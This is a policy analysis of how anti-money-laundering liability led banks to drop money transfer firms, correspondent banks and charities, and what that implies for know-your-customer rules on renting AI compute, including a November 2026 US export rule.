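# Bank de-risking under anti-money-laundering rules and its lessons for compute access controls

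## How liability for customers leads banks to drop whole categories

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, defines de-risking as ending or restricting business with a customer, or a whole category of customers, to avoid risk instead of managing it. De-risking has most affected firms that send money abroad for migrants, banks in poorer countries, and charities working in conflict zones. FATF (2014) cautioned that de-risking is not purely a product of anti-money-laundering rules (AML rules, here including those against terrorist financing), because banks also act out of concern for profitability, capital rules, and their reputation, and out of anxiety after the 2008 financial crisis. This section still starts with AML rules because they make a bank answerable for how well it knows its customers.

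In May 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest Somali money transfer operator, that it would close the firm's account. Money transfer operators are non-bank firms that send money abroad for customers, and they need bank accounts to do so. According to a Dahabshiil press notice, the firm held a British authorisation and had banked with Barclays for over fifteen years. Hammond, in *Somalia/money transfer*, quoted the bank's letter, which said the closure was "not a negative reflection of your Anti-Money Laundering standards" but "a commercial decision" made because of the sector's risks. Hiiraan Online (2013) reported that Barclays closed the accounts of some 250 firms in the same sweep, about 75% of its customers in that trade. Barclays later said publicly that some such firms lacked proper checks, but the firms replied that nobody had told them which checks were missing.

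Dahabshiil sued Barclays under competition law, and in November 2013 a High Court judge ordered the bank to keep serving the firm until trial (Brick Court Chambers, *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays*, 2013). They settled before trial, on terms that gave Dahabshiil time to find another bank and then leave Barclays (Colchester, *Barclays Settles Dispute With Money Transfer Company Dahabshiil*, 2014).

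### What AML rules ask of a bank

The central duty is called know your customer, or KYC. In its *Final Notice* (2025) to Barclays, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explained a fine over one corporate customer and set out what the duty involves. Before opening an account, the bank establishes who the customer is, who owns and controls it if it is a company, where its wealth comes from and what it wants the account for. The bank uses the answers to assess the risk of money laundering. While the account is open, it monitors transactions to see whether they fit what the customer told it, and where the risk is higher it must investigate further, for instance into the source of particular funds. If something does not fit, the bank must act promptly, and it may end the relationship. British banks must also report suspicions of money laundering under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, as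 a legal note on Mondaq explains.

Under the risk-based approach, banks should check customers more strictly where risk is higher and less strictly where it is lower. FATF interprets this principle as ruling out de-risking. It requires banks to end relationships only case by case, where they cannot mitigate the risk, and considers "the wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer" out of line with its standards. FATF also does not expect banks to catch every launderer, and rejected a "zero failure" approach in a 2014 statement. But national regulators and prosecutors impose the fines, not FATF, and banks plan with them in mind.

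Banks rely on other institutions for much of the checking of the people whose money they move. A correspondent bank holds an account for another bank, the respondent, and makes international payments for it. Suppose a furniture maker in Bosnia sells to a shop in Chicago. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, explain that the buyer's and the seller's local banks typically hold no accounts with each other, so the money travels through a correspondent. That correspondent knows the Bosnian bank but has probably never dealt with the furniture maker. FATF (2015) stated that a correspondent must examine the respondent's business, reputation, supervision and AML controls, but does not normally have to check the respondent's own customers. This saves the correspondent a lot of work but exposes it to mistakes that another bank makes in another country. A bank that serves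 a money transfer operator is in much the same position with the operator's customers.

### The decision to keep or drop a customer

Take one account over one year. Let r be the margin it earns before any AML costs, c the cost of checking the customer, p the chance that the authorities penalise the bank over that account, and F the size of the penalty. A bank that cares only about expected profit keeps the customer if

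r > c + pF

and drops the customer otherwise.

Even a small risk of a penalty can lead a bank to drop a customer. Suppose, for illustration, that r is $5,000, c is $4,000, p is 1 in 50,000 and F is $100 million. The account would make the bank $1,000 a year without the penalty, but the expected penalty pF is $2,000, so the bank expects to lose $1,000. It therefore drops a customer who has broken no law and whom it does not particularly suspect. The bank expects to lose money on the account whenever p is above 1 in 100,000.

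FATF wants the bank to manage the risk instead, but extra checks raise c as well as lowering p. In this example, they would make the account worth keeping only if their cost plus the remaining expected penalty came to less than $1,000. Even if the checks were free and halved the risk, the bank would only break even.

The model is crude, since real banks do not know p and may well fear a ruinous penalty more than its expected value warrants, which would make them drop more customers than the inequality predicts. But it explains much of the pattern, including why banks drop small customers first. Margin grows with the business a customer brings, while much of c does not, because the bank has to identify the owners and review the file whether the firm moves $1 million or $50 million. A customer with a margin of $50,000 and the same c, p and F would net the bank $44,000 a year. According to the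 World Bank's *De-risking in the Financial Sector* (2016), the pressure is most acute on clients that generate low volumes but present significant AML risks. The law firm Davis Polk, summarising a 2023 US government strategy, likewise lists small and medium-sized money service businesses and foreign banks with few correspondent transactions among the hardest hit.

The penalty does not shrink in line with the bank's earnings from an account either. In the 2025 Barclays case, which concerned a gold trading company, the FCA found no direct financial benefit to Barclays from its breach and declined to base the fine on revenue. It started from the £46.8 million that had reached the company's account from a firm under investigation for money laundering, and fined the bank £39.3 million after a discount for settling. F is therefore not strictly constant, because an account through which little money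 passes probably exposes a bank to a smaller fine, but that fine can still far exceed anything the account earned.

Banks judge customers by category because investigating each one is expensive. A bank may have a rough idea of the risk in a trade as a whole, but learning where a given firm stands takes staff time. To continue the invented example, if nine in ten money transfer operators are careful, with an expected penalty of $200 each, and one in ten is careless, with an expected penalty of $18,200, the average is still $2,000. Each careful firm would leave the bank $800 a year. But the bank has to investigate ten firms to find nine careful ones, so investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than $720 per firm. If it costs more, the bank does best to drop all ten, even though it knows that most of them are careful. Barclays' letter to Dahabshiil seems to reflect similar reasoning,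 since it raised no complaint about the firm's own standards and pointed to the sector.

The cost of mistakes also falls unevenly. Barclays had kept another money service business, Premier FX, as a client, and its owner misused customers' money. When the firm collapsed in 2018, 167 of its customers lost £10.1 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), Barclays had not known of the misconduct and had reviewed the client nine times, but some reviews were late, and staff had copied text, including errors, from earlier reports. The FCA fined the bank £783,800, and Barclays agreed to pay a further £10.1 million for the affected customers.

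A bank that wrongly refuses a customer loses only the profit it would have made. Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case* (2013) reports that, in the 2013 litigation, the court found that the money transfer firms had been unable to get comparable services from another bank and faced serious consequences, whereas Barclays was unlikely to lose money by serving them until trial. The families of the firms' customers were also at risk. Hammond cites a survey of over 700 households in northern Somalia, which found that 42% of the population relied on remittances and that a third of recipients said they could not afford basic food without them. The variables r, c, p and F include none of these harms to the firms or the families.

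### What raised the expected penalty

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay US authorities about $1.9 billion, including $1.256 billion in forfeiture and $665 million in civil penalties. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, HSBC's American bank had given Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico, whose controls were lax. At least $881 million in drug money passed through the American bank. HSBC also admitted to sanctions violations, but the case mainly concerned its failure to check customers.

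In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty and pay $8.9 billion for violating US sanctions rather than AML rules. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* says the bank knowingly moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, and removed references to them from payment messages. Sanctions require banks to exclude parties a government has named, whereas AML rules mostly name nobody and instead require banks to check customers and decide for themselves whom to exclude. Strictly speaking, then, the case gave banks no new reason to fear a lawful money transfer operator.

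Banks seem to have read it more broadly. BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for litigation, and Borchert and colleagues write that the fine was widely seen as a sign of stricter AML enforcement to come. They say it raised both the expected penalty for breaking the rules and the expense of complying with them, so p, F and c all rose. Employees also had a personal stake in deciding whether to keep a doubtful client, since HSBC clawed back bonuses from its most senior compliance officers and BNP Paribas had to part with 13 employees. BNP Paribas also had to suspend dollar clearing for a year in the business lines concerned.

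FATF thought the fear was misplaced. It pointed out in 2014 that the banks in the big cases had deliberately broken the law, some of them for more than a decade. The objection is serious because if p is close to zero for a bank that makes an honest effort, pF stays small however large F becomes. But the FCA fined Barclays in 2022 and 2025 for lack of care, and its reasons included no finding of intent, so p is not zero for an honest bank. Those fines came too late to explain the 2013 closures. The best evidence for that year is Barclays' reply to a petition, reported in FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*. Barclays said that if it were "caught up in such transactions", regulators might fine it as they had fined other global banks. It had an obvious interest in blaming the regulators, but the statement fits the timing, a few months after the HSBC settlement.

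When asked why they close accounts, banks tend to cite profit, and the World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) also lists it first among the drivers of closures. U.S. Treasury (2023) likewise called profitability the primary factor, while noting that the cost of AML compliance influences it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) objected that this deflects blame, since onerous rules, haphazard enforcement and fear of examiners are arguably what make such customers unprofitable. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a bank that drops a customer when c + pF rises can truthfully say that the account is no longer profitable. They still differ on who could change the outcome. According to Davis Polk's summary, Treasury maintained that the government has limited authority over banks' business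 decisions. That is fair for r, but governments strongly influence c, p and F.

AI policymakers borrowed KYC because large models need a great deal of computing power, which most developers rent from cloud companies and data centre operators. These compute providers can check a renter before granting access, much as a bank checks someone who wants an account. A legal duty to do so is called compute KYC.

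## What happened to money transfer firms, correspondent banks and charities

In the early 2010s, most of the evidence on de-risking was anecdotal, and several G20 governments had no information on how many accounts banks were closing. Researchers have since surveyed money transfer operators, banks and charities. To study correspondent banking, they can also use payment message records, which are far more reliable than survey answers.

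### Money transfer firms

The G20 asked the World Bank to find out how widely banks were dropping money transfer operators. It ran an online survey in the G20 countries between May and August 2015, which 13 governments, 25 banks and 82 operators completed. Of the operators, 46% had received notice that a bank would close one or more of their accounts, in most cases within three months. Some 28% said they had lost access to banking services, and 45% said the same of their agents, the shops and other outlets that take in and pay out the cash. The number of operators reporting at least one closure during the year rose from 24 in 2010 to 45 in 2014.

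Of the 23 operators without access, 17 (74%) kept operating by sending money through other operators, hiring cash management companies to move physical cash, or using personal bank accounts. The other six could no longer operate regularly. Cash is harder to trace than a bank transfer, so the closures probably hid some of the money from the authorities, which AML rules are meant to prevent. Many firms also found another bank. Of the 45 operators that had an account closed or restricted in 2014, only 16 did not open any account that year.

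Even a temporary loss of banking access can do damage. The World Bank's *The Decline in Access to Correspondent Banking Services in Emerging Markets* (2018), which draws on visits to eight countries, describes a global money transfer operator whose local bank froze its six accounts for three days. The bank then closed them without notice in June 2016 because its correspondent had decided to stop dealing with money transfer firms. The operator took three days to recover $50 million, and the recipients waited much longer to collect it.

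Little in the 2015 survey suggests that banks were reacting to misconduct. Neither banks nor operators ranked AML violations by operators among the top five reasons for closures, and 78% of operators reported no record of sanctions or other enforcement action. Only two of the 13 governments knew of a bank that had faced enforcement over its dealings with operators. When the World Bank asked operators what their banks had told them, two explanations came up most often, with 23 mentions each. Some banks did not want even compliant operators' names in their systems because they feared closer supervision. Others said that examiners had told them to stop serving all operators. If examiners did so, officials were partly responsible for the exclusion even though no law required it, though banks also had a reason to blame examiners, since doing so would soften a refusal.

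Large operators fared no better than small ones. Nine of the 15 largest reported an account closure in 2014, compared with 19 of the 37 smallest. The World Bank took this as evidence against the common view that a good reputation and heavy spending on compliance protect a firm. That may be right, but large operators also have more accounts, so they are more likely to have at least one closed.

The survey's main weakness is its sample. The World Bank contacted 3,000 banks and heard from 25, a response rate of 0.8%, and it acknowledges that the bank data are not statistically significant. Among operators, 16% responded, and some answered separately for several countries. A trade association prompted many of them to take part, and firms that had lost accounts had more reason to respond, so 46% is probably too high for the industry as a whole. But the operators that answered included some of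 the biggest, and in some countries they held more than half the market, so the problem was not limited to a few marginal firms.

### Correspondent banks

Most international payment instructions travel over SWIFT, a messaging network for banks. In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, Rice and von Peter (2020) used SWIFT records to count the active correspondents in each corridor, meaning payments from one country to another. An active correspondent is a foreign bank that exchanged messages with banks in the first country. Between 2011 and 2018, the number of active correspondents fell by 20% and the number of corridors fell from 10,800 to 9,800, while the value of payments grew. *New correspondent banking data* (2020), from the central bank committee CPMI, put the fall in active correspondents at 22% by 2019. The fall was 41% in small island developing states and dependent territories.

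A country can lose many correspondent banks and still send and receive payments. Rice and von Peter used data on deposits between banks to check which countries could still pay each other in 2018. Of nearly 46,000 country pairs, at least 14% had a direct link. Another 74% could route payments through one other country, and 6% through two. Eight destinations could not receive money in this way, and four Pacific islands could not send it. Countries therefore rarely lose access completely. More often, their payments have to pass through a longer chain of banks, which may cost more.

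The cost of sending remittances fell in most countries despite the loss of correspondent banks, though it generally fell less where more of them left. Rice and von Peter also point out that every country where costs rose had lost correspondent banks, but this is weak evidence of a link because nearly every country had lost some.

National figures could still hide serious harm to particular firms. Borchert and colleagues looked for it among exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. For the 2023 version of their paper they used surveys of 23 local banks to establish when each had lost correspondents, and they mapped the banks' branches. They then compared exporters in towns where at least one branch belonged to a bank that had lost a correspondent with exporters in towns where none had yet done so. They paired each affected firm with an unaffected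 one from the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity. This left 23,751 firms in 706 towns and cities. The estimate is a difference in differences:

effect = (change in affected firms' exports) − (change in matched firms' exports)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession. The remaining difference is the effect of losing the correspondent bank, provided that the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. Nobody can observe whether they would have, but one can check whether they were moving in parallel before the loss. The main statistical method showed no significant difference in that earlier period, while a second method showed small ones.

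The 2024 version mainly compares firms whose main bank lost a correspondent with similar firms whose main bank did not. Two members of the team summarised the results in IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). An affected firm's likelihood of continuing to export fell by 5.2 percentage points in the short term and by 19.8 points after four years. By then its export revenue was 57% lower than that of similar firms. Some firms made up for this by selling more at home, but many others had lower total revenue, laid off workers or went out of business. Smaller and younger firms suffered most, as did firms whose bank had few correspondents to begin with.

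In the 2023 comparison of towns, employment at affected firms was 3.3% lower within a year and 11.8% lower after four years. When Borchert and colleagues compared firms by main bank instead, the estimated effect on jobs was still negative but imprecise. The size of the effect on exports also depends on the method. The likelihood of exporting fell by 35.2 percentage points after four years in the comparison of towns, compared with 19.8 points in the newer version. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. The *Review of Financial Studies*, a leading finance journal, has accepted the paper, and in that version's abstract Borchert and colleagues again report lower exports, revenue and employment.

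The World Bank's eight-country study found limited macroeconomic effects, which at first seems to conflict with these losses. Its team visited emerging economies in 2017 and interviewed officials, banks and operators. The countries were chosen partly because of concern about de-risking, so the sample should have been biased towards finding harm. Yet most banks replaced the correspondents they lost or managed with fewer. In one country banks and operators lost 158 accounts over four years, and the affected banks established 52 new relationships.

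A few banks fared much worse. One approached 42 potential correspondents, and after six months only one had agreed to take it on. Another had no correspondent for four months and could not meet some of its obligations during that time. A third bank said that switching correspondents had raised its cost per transaction from $9 to between $50 and $60.

The findings probably differ partly because the two teams measured different things. The 57% is an average across firms, in which a small exporter counts as much as a large one. Because small firms suffered most, a country's total exports would fall by much less. Borchert and colleagues also examined trade data for 17 emerging European countries. Export growth was 8 percentage points lower, and import growth 24 points lower, in countries that lost many correspondents than in countries that lost few or none. The World Bank did not compare its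 eight countries with unaffected ones, so it could have missed even national effects this large. None of the eight was in eastern Europe, so both teams may be right about the places they studied.

### Charities

There is less evidence on charities. The World Bank cites a random-sample survey of American nonprofits, in which two-thirds of those working internationally had difficulties with banks. The most common problems included delayed wire transfers (37%), higher fees (33%) and excessive requests for documents (26%). About 42% resorted to carrying cash, which endangers staff and is harder for investigators to trace.

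Banks seem to have kept charities as customers more often than they closed their accounts, but made their transfers slower and more expensive. The World Bank does not include account closures in its list of frequent problems. For a charity delivering emergency aid, a long delay may be nearly as bad as a refusal. The survey covered only American nonprofits, so it cannot show how often businesses sending money to the same places would face the same delays. Some of these problems may come from weak banking systems in the countries where charities work, and those would persist under lighter AML rules.

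In the World Bank's interviews, charities' access to banking "did not come up as a significant issue". This is weak evidence that charities had no problem, because the team met officials, banks, money transfer operators and, in some places, chambers of commerce, and it visited no country in the Middle East or North Africa, where several wars that draw aid have taken place. The team still heard of a correspondent bank that had told a local bank to stop doing business with non-governmental organisations. In another country, local banks did not consider charities high risk but had noticed that their correspondents did.

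Charities also suffer when banks drop other customers. Many charities buy local currency from dealers to pay staff and suppliers. Correspondent banks often regard these dealers as money transfer operators, and banks have closed dealers' accounts for that reason. Where local banks cannot process a payment, a charity may have to deliver aid in a rich country's currency, at exchange rates about 3 percentage points worse.

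### How much of this AML rules caused

AML rules were probably a substantial cause of the closures, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the closures happened. The evidence that AML rules were a cause is stronger for money transfer operators than for correspondent banks.

Borchert and colleagues measured what happens after a bank loses a correspondent. Their firm-level comparison does not depend on why the correspondent left, so the link to AML rules needs separate evidence, and timing provides some. Within corridors, business was no more concentrated among a few correspondents in 2014 than in 2012, but concentration rose steadily after 2014 until 2022. The start of the rise coincided with the BNP Paribas fine of June 2014. This fits the theory that fear of penalties drove banks out, although Borchert and colleagues write that the fine accelerated a decline already under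 way.

The team also asked local banks why correspondents had withdrawn, and 91 banks in 28 economies answered. The main reasons they gave were that the business did not justify the cost of additional checks (37%) and that enforcement of AML rules had become stricter (32%). Only 3% pointed to lower demand from their own customers. However, these banks had to infer the motives of the correspondents that left them.

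Commercial motives are more prominent in other surveys. Rice and von Peter cite a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. About 40% of banks had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy. Around a third had ended relationships that were no longer profitable or cost-effective, whether because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22% cited compliance and reputation. Some of the disagreement with the local banks is about labels, since a higher cost of checks (c in the keep-or-drop inequality) also makes a relationship less profitable. But the cost of checks cannot explain all of the 40%. After 2008 global banks were earning less and wanted less risk, and they would have left some small markets under any AML rules.

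The pattern across countries suggests that both commercial pressures and concerns about money laundering played a part. Rice and von Peter found that countries with stronger growth and trade kept more correspondents, as a commercial explanation would predict. They also found that countries FATF repeatedly listed as high-risk had losses about 20 percentage points larger, compared with an average loss of 24% in the sample. Shorter spells on the list had a weak effect, if any. Countries that appeared more corrupt also lost more correspondents, so it is hard to know how much banks were responding to the list itself rather than to the weaknesses that put a country on it. Since almost every country lost correspondents, listing can explain only why some lost more than others.

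Rice and von Peter conclude that the retreat of correspondent banks "is not indiscriminate", and consider part of it an intended result of efforts against illicit finance. Their finding weakens the claim that AML rules made banks withdraw at random. But it does not show that banks assessed each respondent individually, because a bank that dropped every respondent in a listed country would produce the same pattern.

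The World Bank found in its interviews that global banks seldom left any of the eight countries altogether, and that they cut off some local banks while training others. One prominent bank lost all its foreign correspondents after its top managers were dismissed for money laundering and corruption offences. The World Bank considers that case justified, and it seems to be the kind of result AML rules are meant to produce. The main remaining criticism of de-risking in correspondent banking is that small banks and small markets lost links because checking them cost too much for the business they brought.

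Money transfer operators received much less individual treatment. In almost all of the eight countries, correspondents had told some local banks to stop serving them entirely. Foreign exchange traders, who also handle a lot of cash, faced similar pressure. In one country, the share of these traders with foreign currency accounts at local banks fell from 80% at the end of 2014 to 51% by 2017. A local bank that depends on a few correspondents can hardly refuse such an instruction, so one global bank's policy can cut off firms it has never examined. This is close to the wholesale exclusion that FATF rejects. Misconduct was also rarely among the reasons for closure in the 2015 survey, so the criticism of how AML rules work in practice is fairly strong for money transfer operators.

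Recent evidence on sanctions shows more directly that banks exclude customers whom no government has told them to exclude. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* covers 2021 to 2025. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, among US-sanctioned banks that reported any correspondent, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87% before sanctions to 28% after. This was roughly the purpose of the sanctions. But in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, where sanctions expanded sharply, unsanctioned banks also lost dollar, euro and pound connections, even though they might have been expected to gain some by taking over business from their sanctioned rivals.

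The researchers attribute this to de-risking by correspondents that feared future sanctions, penalties for indirect dealings with sanctioned parties, or the cost of checks. War and political upheaval may account for some of the loss. The effect may also occur only under sanctions on this scale, since Rice and von Peter found that years on the US sanctions list did not predict larger losses between 2012 and 2018. The dispute over the effects of AML rules has been harder to settle, in large part because researchers can't separate what the rules require from what banks do out of caution, as they can with a sanctions list.

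## Whether compute access rules could shut out researchers, startups and regions

Rules on renting AI chips can name the customers that firms must refuse, as sanctions do, or leave firms to judge for themselves, as AML rules mostly do. The best-known early proposal for compute KYC borrowed from AML rules. The rule the US government adopted in November 2026 is closer to a sanctions list, although firms still have to work out which customers it covers.

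### A proposal borrowed from banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to check their largest customers. The requirement would start at roughly the amount of computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million. Above that level, a provider would identify the company, its directors and its ultimate owners, verify the details against government registers, and ask what the computing power was for. It would also monitor usage and report any customer that matched a government "high-risk" profile.

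Egan and Heim's suggested signs of high risk included owners based in a country of concern, senior managers affiliated with its research institutions, internet addresses located there, and funding from an unclear source. Another sign was coming from a country on FATF's high-risk list, so a country's standing under AML rules would also have affected how its firms were treated when they bought compute. A match would lead to a report but not automatically to a refusal, and Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers.

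The paper has a box on lessons from finance. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Some customers then split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Complying with financial crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. The box omits banks' account closures, although FATF had been warning about de-risking since 2014.

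Egan and Heim had already answered part of this worry. Their threshold would have covered only a handful of models at the time, and anyone able to spend tens of millions of dollars on training could afford the checks. Providers usually negotiate such large orders through sales teams, who may already vet customers to make sure they will pay. Most customers would be far below or far above the threshold, so few cases would be in doubt.

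This is a good answer as long as the threshold stays high and providers leave everyone below it alone. But Egan and Heim expected more developers to cross the threshold as training runs got larger. They also suggested that the government could combine their scheme with the lighter checks it was already planning for all cloud customers.

The Department of Commerce proposed those wider checks in January 2024. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The Secretary of Commerce could also have set conditions or prohibitions for customers from particular countries. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure firms, objected that the proposal gave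 too little guidance on what a "risk-based" programme would need to comply. Under a vague standard, even a careful firm has to allow for a penalty, because it cannot tell whether its checks are good enough. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the proposal, still listed it as not enacted.

### The rule of November 2026

Commerce later dealt with rented computing power through export licences for chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that those controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. *The Geopolitical Debates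 Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives two examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 through a Japanese provider.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing power to certain foreign-based customers. The rule covers customers if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will decide applications case by case. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence.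 If it was already serving them, it has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness when a firm deliberately avoids the facts, so a provider can't protect itself by not asking questions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

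TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

threshold ≈ 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is much lower than the level Egan and Heim had in mind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need about two years to perform that many. The rule therefore covers many customers who are far from training frontier models, though 760 chips is far more than most academic groups rent.

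It is less clear how small customers count towards the threshold. BIS refers in one passage to computing power supplied to "an entity", and Wiley describes the threshold the same way, which suggests a separate limit for each customer. Elsewhere BIS refers to "companies", and Morrison Foerster describes a limit on access at a single data centre or across several linked ones, which suggests all such customers count together. The firm calls aggregation a key issue for industry to raise before comments close in January 2027. It also advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve customers from the listed countries separate from the rest.

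### Which customers a provider would refuse

The keep-or-drop inequality, r > c + pF, gives very different results for small and large renters. This comparison assumes that an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, that a quarter of this is margin, and that the penalty F is $100 million, as in the banking example. A university group that rents eight H100s for two weeks and nothing else that year uses 2,688 chip-hours and brings in about $2,000 of margin. A frontier developer that rents 10,000 for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours and brings in $16.2 million. The costs of checks and the probabilities are also assumed.

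| | University group, no risk of penalty | University group, small risk of penalty | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (r) | $2,000 | $2,000 | $16,200,000 |
| Cost of checks (c) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of penalty (p) | 0 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected penalty (pF) | $0 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected profit | $1,000 | −$1,000 | $15,900,000 |

The provider keeps the developer even though a penalty is fifty times as likely as with the university group. It would refuse the developer only if the chance of a penalty, p, were above 16%, but the university group becomes unprofitable once p is above 1 in 100,000.

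Whether a provider will serve a small customer therefore depends mostly on whether p is really zero. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, eight chips are about 1% of it and the provider runs little risk. If it applies to all covered customers at a site together, 95 such groups would reach it, and any one of them could take the data centre over the limit. The operator would then have to establish where every renter's parent company is based and keep a running total. Refusing everyone from the listed countries would be simpler, and the lost margin would be small.

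The penalty could also be worse than a fine. BIS warns that data centres may "face future export restrictions" if they continue to serve covered customers without a licence. A bank can pay a large fine and keep operating, but a firm that rents out advanced chips may not survive if it can't buy more of them.

A shortage of chips could also make refusals more likely. When a provider can rent all its chips to other customers at the same price, it loses almost nothing by turning away the university group. The r in the inequality should then be the extra margin this customer brings over the next one in the queue, which may be close to zero. Banks seldom face such a firm limit on how many accounts they can hold.

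These figures are sensitive to c, the cost of checking a customer. If a provider can check a university automatically for a few dollars, it can tolerate about twice the risk of a penalty before refusing. The $1,000 figure is more realistic for a young company owned by funds in several countries.

### Resellers as respondent banks

Many customers could rent chips through a regional reseller, which buys computing power in bulk from a large operator. The operator is like a correspondent bank and the reseller like its respondent, because the operator knows the reseller but may not know who uses the chips. The new rule covers computing power that a data centre provides "directly or indirectly", so an operator can't safely ignore its resellers' customers. This may be stricter than FATF's standard for correspondent banks, which normally doesn't require them to check their respondents' customers.

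US officials had already begun to delegate know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A chip export rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows certain sales to China if the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. An operator that doubts a reseller's checks can audit them, but for a small reseller the audit may cost more than the contract earns. If the operator ends the contract instead, all the reseller's customers lose their supplier, including those the operator would have accepted directly.

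### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

In banking, the customers that looked risky were often small, and a small transfer can still finance an attack. Exempting money transfer operators below any size limit from AML checks would therefore have left a gap. Frontier training, however, requires thousands of chips, so the danger that worries governments increases with the size of the order. A size threshold can exempt most researchers with little loss of security, as long as providers trust the exemption and customers can't easily split a large project into small orders. The largest customers are the most concerning but also the most profitable, so providers are more likely to check them too little than to refuse them.

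Compute providers also have some information that banks lack. Egan and Heim point out that providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much computing power each customer uses. They are less able to tell what a customer uses it for, because many promise not to look at customers' data.

People who are refused compute have more alternatives than the money transfer firms did. They can try another provider, including a Chinese one, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on a few chips of their own. Tan notes that BIS has had limited power to restrict what data centres in the United States rent out, because sales within the country are not exports. The new rule deals mainly with overseas data centres, so a customer that loses access in Malaysia might still find it in Virginia. But an open-weight model is a poor substitute for someone who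 wants to study how training works, and other providers won't help if they all respond to the rule the same way.

Enforcement may be weak at first, which would lower p and make refusals less common. Tan cites findings by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that BIS is already stretched thin by its work on physical exports. Banking suggests that refusals could later increase suddenly, since the penalties against the Bank of Boston in 1985 and BNP Paribas in 2014 each preceded a marked change in how other banks behaved.

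### What technology firms have already done

Technology firms have sometimes excluded more people than US sanctions required. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack deactivated accounts it had linked to Iran and other sanctioned places. Some belonged to people who lived elsewhere and had only visited Iran. Slack apologised and restored the accounts it had closed by mistake. The code-hosting company GitHub is a less clear example, because it said sanctions required the restrictions it placed on Iranian developers in 2019. It restored full service in 2021 after obtaining a US licence.

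The US Treasury tried to reduce this kind of caution in September 2022 with General License D-2, which let firms offer Iranians a wider range of internet services, including cloud services. An earlier version had covered only "personal" communications. Treasury dropped that condition because companies found it hard to verify, which suggests that a legal permission does little good if firms cannot easily tell whether a customer qualifies.

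AI companies have also set their own conditions, which cover access to models rather than chips. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity verification for organisations seeking access to some of its most advanced models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by firms from countries where it does not offer its services, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's policy excludes companies that no government had told it to refuse, but it is not simply over-compliance, because Anthropic cited security as well as legal risk.

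The effect of the November 2026 rule on small customers will take longer to see. The rule has been in force for just over two weeks, and data centres that already served covered customers do not yet need a licence. Even if few refusals are reported this winter, that will be weak evidence of how providers will behave after the first large penalty.

### Researchers

The rule depends on where an institution is headquartered, not on anyone's nationality, so it does not cover a Chinese doctoral student at a Canadian university. A laboratory at a Chinese university is covered, but the government requires its exclusion only above the threshold and without a licence. A provider that turns away the student, or refuses the laboratory eight chips that count as a small order, goes beyond what the rule requires.

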